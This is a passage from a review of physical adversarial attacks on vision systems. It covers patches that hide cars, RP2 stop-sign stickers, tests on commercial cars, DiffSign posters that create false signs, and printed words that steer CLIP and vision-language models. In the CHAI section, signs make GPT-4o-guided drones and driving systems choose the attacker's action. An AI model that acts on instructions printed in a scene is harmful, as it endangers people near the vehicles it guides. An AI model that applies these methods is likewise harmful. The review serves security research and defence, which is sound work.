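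If an attack succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 97%. The camera distance is a larger concern. Yan and colleagues call 1.5 metres a far-range view for surveillance, but few surveillance cameras are that close to the people they record.

Du and colleagues tested from much farther away, photographing a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, lay on the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, placed on the ground around the car so that a driver could park inside the pattern. In their example pictures, the detector's scores for the cars fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40, below the detection threshold.

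The physical results in Woo and Lee's paper of June 2026 seem to be the same measurements. The caption of their table credits it to Du and colleagues, and the heights, sites and printed sizes match. The table gives the average objectness score with the patch as a fraction of the average without it. On the side street, roof patches reduced this fraction to between 0.20 and 0.34, which would lower the score of a car that normally gets 0.9 to about 0.3 or less. The strips on the ground reduced it only to 0.43 for one car and 0.75 for another. At 0.75, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still score about 0.67 and stay visible to the detector. In the car park, the roof patch gave 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75, depending on the car and the light.

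The strips had done better in Woo and Lee's digital tests, with an average reduction of 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, while a roof patch always moves with it. They also ran digital tests with random patterns, which show how much of the effect comes from just covering the car. A random roof patch cut the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 20%, and the optimised one cut it to 6%.

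They also conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow during the optimisation does not help the attack, but this depends on the measure. The patches trained without simulated weather usually reduced objectness more, while those trained with it reduced mean average precision more for every placement, in both clear pictures and bad weather. Mean average precision is probably the more relevant measure, since the attacker wants the detector to miss the car.

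To make physical tests repeatable, Bagley and colleagues stood life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and showed each patch on a flat screen, so that every pattern appeared in the same place. They recorded at distances from 2 to 9 metres and at angles of up to 45 degrees to the side, using a black screen and random noise as controls. The patches' effect tended to fade with distance, but erratically, with large jumps at some distances. The unpatched cut-outs also became harder to detect from farther away, which was a problem in the early stop-sign tests too.

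When real people wore them, the patch by Bagley and colleagues and the one by Thys and colleagues both usually failed if the wearer moved or turned. Bagley and colleagues also physically tested their patches on detectors they had not trained against, and judged the results not good enough to report.

*Breaking the Illusion*, by Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, tested a printed patch in a fixed indoor scene with a few household objects and found that lighting could make it fail. The patch was of a type that can work near its targets without touching them. When the picture was overexposed, the printed patch had no effect, although a digital copy worked at every brightness tested. Under coloured light, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 with the printed patch in view, but 0.14 when software applied the closest matching colour change to a picture with the digital copy. The digital test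 therefore made the attack look far stronger than it was.

Differences in test conditions help reconcile these results. Du and colleagues optimised each patch on 500 or more photographs of the place where they would use it, with the camera always overhead at a fixed height, so their patches had to work under fewer conditions than a patch on someone walking past a camera. Successes in uncontrolled settings have weaker support. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) claims consistently high physical success rates for patches on vehicles and people, but it shows example pictures and gives no rates or numbers of trials.

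### AdvScene and the operational envelope

A success rate depends on which distances and angles the tester chose. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, propose to report the whole set of conditions under which a patch works. Let θ describe one way of viewing the scene, including where the camera stands relative to the object, where it points, and how far it zooms in. Let S(θ) be 1 if the attack succeeds in that view and 0 if it fails. The operational envelope is

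$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

where Θ contains all the views under consideration. Mapping this set with real photographs would take thousands of them for every patch, so Yuan and Zhang build a digital copy of a real place and photograph that instead:

1. They photograph the scene from many sides without a patch and reconstruct it by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs that software can draw from any viewpoint.
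2. They choose one photograph, the anchor view, and use an existing attack to make a patch for it.
3. They add the patch to the reconstruction. Blobs already on the object's surface keep their positions and change only in colour and opacity, while new blobs supply the fine pattern. Penalties keep the new blobs close to the surface and the rest of the scene unchanged.
4. They draw the scene from new positions and run the model on each picture.

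The third step differs from the usual shortcut of using software to warp a flat patch and paste it onto a photograph. A pasted patch can still face the camera when a real one would be turned almost edge-on.

To check the method, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder) and ran a targeted attack on an image classifier. They took about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera's position for each, and rendered the reconstruction from the same position. The printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of photographs, the AdvScene versions in 45.96% of matching renderings, and pasted patches in 51.72%. Agreement, defined as 100% minus the difference between the success rates on real and simulated pictures, was 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for pasted patches.

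| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
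| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |

The overall figures compare averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. For close, steep views, the pasted patches gave a predicted success rate of about 60% when the real rate was almost zero. Their overall agreement still exceeded 93%, partly because the predicted rate was too low for views from the front. The 99.30% therefore doesn't mean that 99.30% of individual pictures gave the same result.

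The groups are a better test, and AdvScene does well on it up to 3 metres, staying within about 5 percentage points of the printed patch. Beyond that distance, it overestimates the attack by 15 to 17 points and is less accurate than simple pasting. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small reconstruction errors matter more when the object occupies few pixels, and they base their main conclusions on the nearer views.

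They then applied the method to 59 scenes centred on a single object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, drawing 2,457 views of each. Their main finding is that attacks that succeed in the anchor view often fail outside a narrow range of views. Targeted attacks quickly lost their effect as the camera moved sideways, up, down, closer or farther away. Rotating the camera about its line of sight mattered less, because the patch keeps its size and shape in the picture. Attacks that only had to cause some error, or make an object disappear, worked over a wider range. In the driving scenes, the range of views where attacks worked was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only and moving one way makes the sign more oblique.

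Difficult views cause errors even without a patch. For untargeted and disappearance attacks, Yuan and Zhang therefore subtract the failure rate on the same views without the patch and report only the difference.

They also tested which parts of an attack widen the range of distances and angles at which it works. Without EOT, the patches had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Strong EOT widened the range considerably, but strengthening the simulated changes further brought no consistent gain. Geometric transformations such as rotation, scaling and perspective helped, while blur and camera noise alone did almost nothing. The printability and smoothness penalties hardly changed the range. Larger patches worked better but failed at the same extreme distances and angles.

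The patches may work only in a narrow range of conditions partly because Yuan and Zhang made each one from a single photograph. Training on hundreds of views, as Du and colleagues did, might widen that range. Yuan and Zhang also tested printed patches only on a classifier, so nobody has confirmed the results for disappearing traffic signs with real prints.

AdvScene handles only flat, rigid patches in mostly still scenes. Yuan and Zhang leave out patterns on 3D objects, displays that change over time, and cloth that folds, so the method doesn't yet apply to an adversarial T-shirt on someone walking. They also leave out shadows, weather, motion blur and glare. They test a single camera model, while many self-driving cars combine cameras with radar or laser scanners.

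### Do people notice a "natural-looking" patch?

Someone may remove a patch that looks strange, even if it works. Many researchers therefore claim that their patterns look natural. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and checked the evidence for such claims. Researchers had claimed that 20 of the attacks looked natural or stealthy, but had tested only five of those claims with people. Li, Zhang and colleagues count 11 claims with no reported experiment to support them, but the full table in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World* has a dash in place of a method for 13.

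The five tests with people measured different things. In one, participants chose whether an altered object belonged to its true class or the attacker's target class. This shows that people still recognised the object, but they can easily recognise a car that also looks bizarre. In a second, participants judged whether an image was "natural and realistic", and a third combined recognition with a score from 1 to 10. In a fourth, participants ranked patches against each other, which can identify the least odd patch even if all of them look odd. According to the table, only the fifth compared the patches with real images.

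Li and colleagues tested five attacks that disguise cars, all in the same way. They used a driving simulator to make 2,688 pictures, including some of unaltered cars and cars with harmless painted designs. Each of 126 people looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93. The highest-rated attack averaged 2.77, and it was not one of the two designed to look natural.

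The naturalness rating also depended on the view. Changing the distance, angle or light improved it by up to 35%, and cars generally looked more natural from farther away. This is a limited advantage for attackers, because patches also tend to become less effective with distance. The view also changed how some attacks ranked. One pattern looked more natural than another overall but less natural at 10 metres, so a study that tests a single view can favour the attack that looks more natural from that view.

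Making a patch look natural also seems to weaken the attack. In a digital comparison by Yan and colleagues, a patch made to resemble a natural image reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 12.1%, while the unconstrained patch by Thys and colleagues reduced it to 5.7%. On YOLOv3, the figures were 34.9% and 13.9%.

None of this directly measures whether a passer-by would notice anything. The participants, mostly students, knew they were judging naturalness and saw simulated cars on a screen. A pedestrian who isn't looking for anything odd might miss a pattern that scored 2.77. A more direct test would give people an unrelated task within sight of the patch and ask afterwards what they had noticed.

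### What a certified defence guarantees

Most defences against patches are designed to find and erase the pattern, but a new pattern may get past them. A certified defence instead provides a proof that, for a particular picture, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch's pattern or position.

One way to get such a proof is to classify strips of the picture separately and return the most common answer. For a picture 224 columns wide, the defence uses 224 overlapping vertical strips, each 20 columns wide and starting one column after the last, with strips at the right edge wrapping around to the left. A patch 30 columns wide can touch at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 strips. At worst, it switches all 49 from the most common answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 98. If the lead was more than 98 strips, the patch cannot change the result.

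Pictures with a smaller lead get no guarantee, and a wider patch requires a larger lead. A patch of 60 columns can touch 79 strips, so the winner needs a lead of more than 158 out of 224 votes. Judging each strip without the rest of the picture also tends to make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The proof shows only that the answer won't change, so it can also hold for a wrong answer.

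The limit applies to the patch's size in the picture, not on paper. The 24-centimetre patch that Yan and colleagues tested appears about three times as wide at 0.5 metres as at 1.5 metres, so the guarantee can cover it at the longer distance but not at the shorter one. The proof also assumes a single patch, so the three strips that Du and colleagues laid around a car would need a separate calculation, even if each were small enough by itself.

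## Stickers on stop signs, tested on commercial cars

Researchers often target stop signs in physical attacks because a car that misses one can cause a crash. For years they tested their stickers only on neural networks they had trained or downloaded themselves. Commercial cars also have software that determines how the car responds when the network detects a sign at one moment and misses it at the next, and this software affects which attacks can work.

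### How RP2 makes a sticker

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed the best-known stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for a change δ to a stop sign that makes a classifier output a chosen wrong label y\*, such as "Speed Limit 45".

The attacker can't repaint the street behind the sign, so a mask M, like the one for patches, limits where the change can go. Eykholt and colleagues found good positions for it in two passes. They first let the optimiser alter the whole sign, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes to concentrate them on a few sensitive spots. Then they put the mask over those spots and optimised again. They shaped some masks like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

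The turtle's makers simulated every change of view in software. Eykholt and colleagues thought that simulation might miss some physical effects, so they also photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light. They added random cropping, changes of brightness and shifts in software. The sticker has to work on average over this whole collection X^V:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

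The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. NPS is a printability penalty, as in the patch attacks. In the last term, x_i is one photograph, and T_i moves and turns the sticker to match the sign's position and angle in it. J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from "Speed Limit 45". The attacker prints the result, cuts out the masked parts and glues them to the sign.

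### Results on classifiers and detectors

Eykholt and colleagues trained two small classifiers. LISA-CNN sorted 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German collection in which they had replaced the stop signs with American ones. For the stationary test, they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

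| Share classified as the chosen speed limit | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, 15 positions | 100% | 80% |
| Drive-by | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| With a looser, partly random crop | 70% | 60% |

They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the clean sign correctly under the same conditions, so poor visibility alone could not produce a success. Some of the successes behind the 100% rate were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "Stop" 31%. A second design, with stickers that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE", produced the target label from only 10 of the 15 positions.

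The last row of the table shows a larger limitation. In the main tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it in the same way each time, whereas a car has to find the sign first. The attack was also white-box. Fleet Management Weekly's *Researchers show simple stickers trick self driving cars* (2017) quotes the researchers' FAQ, in which they wrote that "this attack would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars."

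Eykholt and colleagues compared their sign with a photograph of real graffiti and argued that people would ignore both, but they report no test of this. A driver can still read the word STOP between the stickers, so the correct classification hasn't changed, though a city worker might well remove the stickers.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon reported that two common object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still found the altered signs. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), the inventors of RP2 adapted it to detectors. The new loss was the highest probability of "stop sign" in any box, similar to the loss in the patch attacks. They also replaced the first term with a smoothness penalty, because the original stickers came out pixelated and lost their effect at a distance.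 During the optimisation, they placed and rotated the sign at random.

They then filmed a real stop sign with two rectangular stickers, starting 30 feet away. YOLOv2, the detector they had optimised against, missed the sign in 85.0% of frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. In a similar test, Faster R-CNN, which they had not optimised against, missed it in 58.9% of frames in the laboratory and 18.9% outdoors, so moving outdoors and changing the detector together cut the miss rate by more than three quarters.

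The detector's task in this test was also easier than it would be in a car. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, explains that this version of YOLO could detect only one traffic sign, the stop sign, so it didn't have to tell one sign from another. Eykholt and colleagues also left open how the attack would affect a complete vehicle. They expected a car to act on what it detects in the majority of frames, in which case an attack that fools the detector in 63.5% of them would usually succeed.

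### Four cars on the road

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), which they describe as the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial systems. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024 whose dashboards show the signs the car has recognised. They estimate that these cars represent at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They published five model names, including one decoy, so that readers could not match the results to a manufacturer.

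Wang and colleagues tested the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) introduced SIB and used it both to hide real objects from a detector and to make the detector report objects that weren't there. FTE is a 2022 attack on traffic-sign detectors by Jia and colleagues. Carmakers don't publish their networks, so Wang and colleagues built each attack on a surrogate, either YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, and relied on it transferring to the cars. They used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, and drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination of car, attack, surrogate and sign.

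Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Three runs per combination is very few. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three runs, and the same chance of failing in all three. The description of the two successful combinations as "highly reliable (100%)" rests on six drives in total. The failures are better supported because there are so many of them. If all 30 combinations had worked about half the time, roughly three quarters would have given mixed results, but none did.

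Most of the stickers didn't work, but the university's publicity emphasised the danger. UC Irvine (2025) quotes Ningfei Wang, the lead author, as correctly explaining that anyone with a colour printer, a computer with a graphics card and free software can make these stickers.

### Spatial memorisation

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason, a design they call spatial memorisation. When one of these cars detects a sign, it stores the detection until it is no longer needed, for example until the car has passed the sign's position. If the network then stops detecting the sign, the car still acts as if the sign is there. This makes sense for ordinary driving, because a speed limit still applies when a passing lorry briefly blocks the sign.

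The design makes hiding attacks harder and may make appearing attacks easier. A hiding attack is meant to keep the car from detecting a real sign, and it fails if the car detects the sign even once during the approach. An appearing attack is meant to make the car report a sign that isn't there, and a single false detection may be enough.

To put numbers on this, divide the approach into n segments and let f_i be the chance that the attack fools the network in segment i. Suppose for now that the segments are independent, so that success in one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of hiding the sign in all of them is then the product of the separate chances. Wang and colleagues call this system-level rate SysHA:

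$$\mathrm{SysHA} = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_n$$

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. The chance of failing in segment i is 1 − f_i, so the system-level rate for appearing attacks, SysAA, is

$$\mathrm{SysAA} = 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

With five segments and a 50% chance in each, the probability of hiding a sign in all five segments is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The probability of making a false sign appear in at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The usual metric, the average share of frames in which the attack works, would be 50% for both.

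| Chance in each of five segments | Hiding a sign | Making a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 77.4% | more than 99.99% |

A hiding attack that fools the network in 95% of segments still fails on almost one approach in four. The early guess about majority voting mattered for the same reason. An attack that succeeds in 84.8% of drive-by frames would win a majority vote, but if the car remembers signs, the other 15.2% of frames may be enough to defeat it.

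### From 56.8% to 6.6%

When Wang and colleagues applied SysHA to RP2, the success rate fell from an average of 56.8% over all distances to 6.6%. Most of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities across the six segments of the approach. If the attack had an independent 56.8% chance of success in each segment, it would hide the sign on only 3.4% of approaches.

The product is even lower because the rates are unequal. Two segments at 50% each give 25%, while one at 90% and one at 10% have the same average but give 9%. Multiplying RP2's six actual rates gives 0.65%. In a hiding attack, a high rate in one segment can't make up for a low rate in another as it does in an average, because the car needs to detect the sign only once.

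The published figure is 6.6%, about ten times as high as 0.65%, because the plain product assumes that the car gets exactly six separate chances to store the sign. The real number of chances depends on how fast the car drives and how long it must see a sign before storing it, and Wang and colleagues averaged SysHA over a range of speeds and memorisation times.

Suppose a car approaches a sign at 25 mph, covering the last 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds. If it needs half a second to store a sign, it gets about five chances, and an attack that works 56.8% of the time on each will hide the sign on 5.9% of approaches. If it needs 1.3 seconds, it gets two chances, and the same attack will hide the sign on 32% of approaches. An average over such cases is well above the rate for the cars that are hardest to fool. The 6.6% therefore describes a range of possible cars, and the result for any one car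 could be much higher or lower.

Both formulas also depend on the segments being independent, which they probably aren't. The print, the sign and the light stay the same for the whole approach, so a sticker that was printed too pale may fail at every distance. If the five segments in the earlier example always succeeded or failed together, hiding and appearing would both work 50% of the time. The real success rate for hiding is presumably between 3.1% and 50%.

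For RP2, though, the conclusion holds even if the segments are not independent, because a hiding attack's overall success rate can't exceed its rate in its weakest segment. RP2's six rates average 56.8% and multiply to 0.65%, so at least one must be about 20% or less. A car that gets a chance to store the sign in that segment will do so at least about 80% of the time, whatever happens in the others.

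### What memorisation leaves unexplained

Memorisation may not be the main reason the attacks failed. One of the four cars, which Wang and colleagues call C1, showed no sign of memorisation, yet no attack worked on it. Something else must have stopped the attacks on C1, and it may also have stopped many of the attacks on the other cars before memorisation could have any effect.

The most likely explanation is poor transfer. The 2018 stickers did much worse on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv2, and neither test involved any memory. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated comparison in which a false stop sign made with SIB fooled YOLOv3, its surrogate, in 98.6% of pictures. It fooled seven other detectors in about 5% of pictures on average. A commercial network, trained on data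 that nobody outside the company has seen, may well differ from the surrogate even more than those seven did.

Some attacks may also have failed because they were reproduced imperfectly. Wang and colleagues had to recreate other researchers' attacks from incomplete published descriptions. Ma and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with Wang's, found no official code for SIB and gave up on measuring FTE's effectiveness because its paper omits important settings. A car that resists a weaker reproduction may still be vulnerable to the original attack.

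The low speed also makes hiding attacks harder. At 5 mph, the last 30 metres take more than 13 seconds, five times as long as at 25 mph. A camera that records 30 frames a second would take about 400 pictures of the sign instead of 80, and one or two good ones might be enough for the car to recognise it. A sticker that fails to hide a sign at 5 mph might therefore do better in faster traffic. The extra time helps an appearing attack, so a failure at 5 mph is stronger evidence that the attack doesn't work.

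The difference between 6.67% and 51.6% therefore reflects several effects. The original papers mostly counted single frames, often with a network that the attacker could inspect. Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign, with unknown networks and reproduced attacks. The formulas show that memorisation alone could produce a drop of this size for hiding attacks, but C1 shows that it wasn't the only cause. Separating memorisation from the other causes would require reading the network's frame-by-frame output inside a commercial car, which an outsider normally can't do.

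### False signs in two commercial cars

If one detection is enough to make a car register a false sign, appearing attacks should work much better on commercial cars. Ma and colleagues reported such a result in November 2025. Their attack, DiffSign, produces a poster that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but that should look to a person like an advertisement or street art.

Earlier attacks of this kind set the value of each pixel separately, which leaves a pattern that looks like noise. DiffSign steers Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions:

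1. The attacker takes a description of a real sign, including its shape, colour and wording, and replaces the part that people rely on most. For a stop sign, the word "STOP" might give way to a painted ghost.
2. Stable Diffusion draws the picture. If a detector, here YOLOv5, already finds the target sign in it, the program crops that object out, so that later changes affect the object and not the scenery. It then pastes the picture into a street scene at a random position, with other simulated changes of view.
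3. One loss rises when the detector's confidence in the target sign falls below its detection threshold. A second loss uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to keep the picture close to the replacement description.
4. The program adjusts the random noise from which Stable Diffusion starts, along with one of its text inputs, and repeats.

Without the first loss, the pictures almost never fooled the detector. Removing the second loss made them fool it slightly more often for stop signs, but the word "STOP" tended to reappear, which made the picture an ordinary stop sign.

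Ma and colleagues printed the results as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. YOLOv5 detected the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. It detected a false 5 km/h speed limit in more than 96% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night, but its detection rate for the false stop sign fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night. DiffSign also transferred better than SIB, averaging 82.7% over eight detectors in the simulated comparison, while SIB averaged 17.0%.

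They then drove two production cars of unnamed brands past posters placed in front of the car or off to the side. The targets were a 5 km/h limit and a "Children Crossing" sign. An observer in the back seat checked whether the target sign appeared on the car's display. After every run, they moved the car away and made sure it had cleared its memory, so that a sign stored from one run wouldn't count as a success in the next. The attack succeeded 97% of the time, with ten runs per scenario.

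This is what SysAA predicts, but it doesn't prove that memorisation made the difference. DiffSign also transfers better than the older attacks, and the signs differed from those in the earlier study. A fairer test would run a hiding attack and an appearing attack that fool single frames about equally well on the same car. Ma and colleagues write that they don't understand why DiffSign transfers so well, and they list the small number of cars and signs among the study's limitations.

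They also suggest that memorisation would raise the attack's success rate on the night-time stop sign to 100% in a real car. The formula makes a high figure plausible, since five independent chances at 47.8% give a 96% chance of at least one success. But they drove the two commercial cars only on a sunny afternoon, and one of the cars can't recognise stop signs at all.

A car that shows a false sign on its dashboard will not necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a driving simulator, where DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs and SIB in none. They attributed the difference to the distance at which each poster could be recognised. In their outdoor videos, YOLOv3 recognised the DiffSign poster from 30 metres, but the SIB poster only from about 15. One detection may be enough to light up a display, but the car must detect the sign early enough to react. SysAA counts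 a detection at any distance, so it can overstate how often an appearing attack would change how a car drives.

### Would people notice the false sign?

In a hiding attack, people should still see the real sign. An appearing attack needs the reverse, because if passers-by also take the poster for a stop sign, the car has made the same mistake as everyone else. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people about both the false sign and how ordinary it looked:

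| Picture | "There is a real sign here" | "Likely to appear in daily life" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90% | not reported |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| An earlier text-to-image attack, no "STOP" text | 26% | 18% |
| The same attack with "STOP" text | 68% | 63% |

About one in five participants thought the DiffSign picture contained a real sign, so for them it hardly counted as an adversarial example. Of all participants, 59% did not think the picture was likely to appear in daily life. DiffSign therefore looks more ordinary than SIB, but most people still don't find it ordinary. The participants were also judging still pictures while answering a question about signs, which is a different task from driving past a billboard.

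A further test with 100 people helps explain why the trick works. Ma and colleagues generated stop signs with one feature missing and compared how often people and the detector recognised them. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of people recognised the sign, but the detector still did in 82% of cases. Without the usual shape, 35% of people recognised it, and the detector did in 62% of cases. People seem to rely mainly on the word, and the detector more on shape and colour, so an attacker can remove the word and keep the rest.

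Ma and colleagues propose training detectors to rely more on the text on a sign. That should help, because an attacker would then have to put the text back, where people would notice it. The ready-made defences they tried did less well. One cut DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs.

A criminal could also put up a forged sign, which would fool drivers too. DiffSign is better than a forgery only if the attacker wants to go unnoticed or to be able to claim that the poster was art.

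### Stickers since the car tests

Two later papers on altered signs went back to testing academic networks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) moves the pattern to the edges of the sign. The inventors of RP2 had guessed in 2018 that an attack on a sign's outline might still work at distances where a camera can't make out fine detail. The 2025 attack's success rate was much the same from different angles but still fell with distance. However, the prints were on A4 paper, far smaller than a real sign, so they would have looked far away even from nearby.

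*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RP2 to test a defence. Two printed bars covering about 19% of a real Speed Limit 35 sign made four ordinary classifiers misread it in 10 of 16 photographs. With the defence, the same four designs misread it in 4 of 16. The attack was generated using other networks, so these errors show that RP2 can still transfer between academic models nine years after its publication. The photographs were taken from between 76 centimetres and 4.6 metres away, and a car at 25 mph travels 4.6 metres in less than half a second.

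## Printed words that vision-language models obey

The detector that DiffSign fooled recognised stop signs more by shape and colour than by the word "STOP". A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in words, can also read the words on a sign. An attacker may therefore be able to mislead it more simply, with a plainly printed sign and no optimised pattern.

### An apple with a note on it

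The best-known early case involved CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text. As The Decoder reported, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note reading "iPod". Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. In a digital example, they overlaid the same word eight times on a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

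CLIP turns a picture and each possible label into vectors, then picks the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's, meaning the smallest angle between them. OpenAI trained it on pictures with captions so that the vectors for a picture and its caption would point in similar directions. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, which probably explains why CLIP learned to read.

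As a result, a thing and its written name have similar representations. OpenAI found a single unit in CLIP that responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another unit responded to piggy banks and dollar signs. Dollar signs written over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

The note can change CLIP's answer without hiding the apple. In a simplified example, suppose the fruit adds 1 to the picture's vector in the "apple" direction and the note adds 1.5 in a perpendicular "iPod" direction. The cosine is then 0.55 for "apple" and 0.83 for "iPod", so CLIP favors "iPod" even though the apple's contribution hasn't changed. CLIP also multiplies the cosines by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so a lead of only 0.05 makes one label about 150 times as likely as another.

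Later models answer questions about a picture, and the words that mislead them depend on the question. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, took 100 questions that the LLaVA-1.5 model had answered correctly and put a word in the middle of each picture. The attack worked best when the word was a possible answer and suited the picture. If the question is what someone has on their wrist, "bracelet" meets both conditions, unlike "Jessica". In two pictures where they tried many positions, the word was most effective near the object the question asked about.

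### Misleading labels and instructions

The note on the apple is a misleading label because it makes the model misidentify the object. An instruction changes what the model does, and it can work even if the model describes everything in view correctly. One way to tell them apart is to ask the model what is in the scene and what to do next. A misleading label makes the first answer wrong, which may make the second wrong too, while an instruction needs to affect only the second.

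In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested both labels and instructions on systems that use a vision-language model to guide a vehicle. Two of the tests used labels. In one, they put a police department's name on a civilian car so that a drone searching for a patrol car would follow it instead. In the other, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and a sign labeled the crowded roof as safe. The third test used signs with driving instructions on DriveLM, which asks a model a series of questions about a car's camera views before choosing an action.

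Their method chooses the wording and colours of one sign that should work in many pictures:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i\big]$$

Here π is the wording and colours, g adds the sign to picture I_i, p is the system's written task, and f is the model. The sum counts the pictures in which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer y_i. A language model first generates short phrases and learns from the target model's responses which ones work. The program then tests combinations of phrase and colours, sampling more often from those that succeed. The attacker must know the task and be able to query the model, but doesn't need to see its internals.

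Burbano and colleagues then tried the signs on pictures they had not used to design them:

| Attacker's goal | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the crowded roof | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| Land on the crowded roof | InternVL2.5 | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Identify a civilian car as the police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% |
| Identify a civilian car as the police car | InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | 66.5% |
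| Choose the attacker's driving action | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Choose the attacker's driving action | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |

All of these signs were digital. The roofs and police cars came from a simulator, and the driving pictures were real street photographs with the sign added by software. There were just over 100 pictures in all. InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so the driving instruction raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

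Optimising a sign over several pictures helped it work on new ones, as in expectation over transformation. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate landing sign for each picture, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 84% of those pictures but only 48% of new ones. The wording usually mattered more than the colours, but it was not always enough by itself. In the landing test, black and white signs with well-chosen phrases succeeded 25.5% of the time against GPT-4o, and choosing the colours as well raised this to 72.8%.

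### Robots that read real signs

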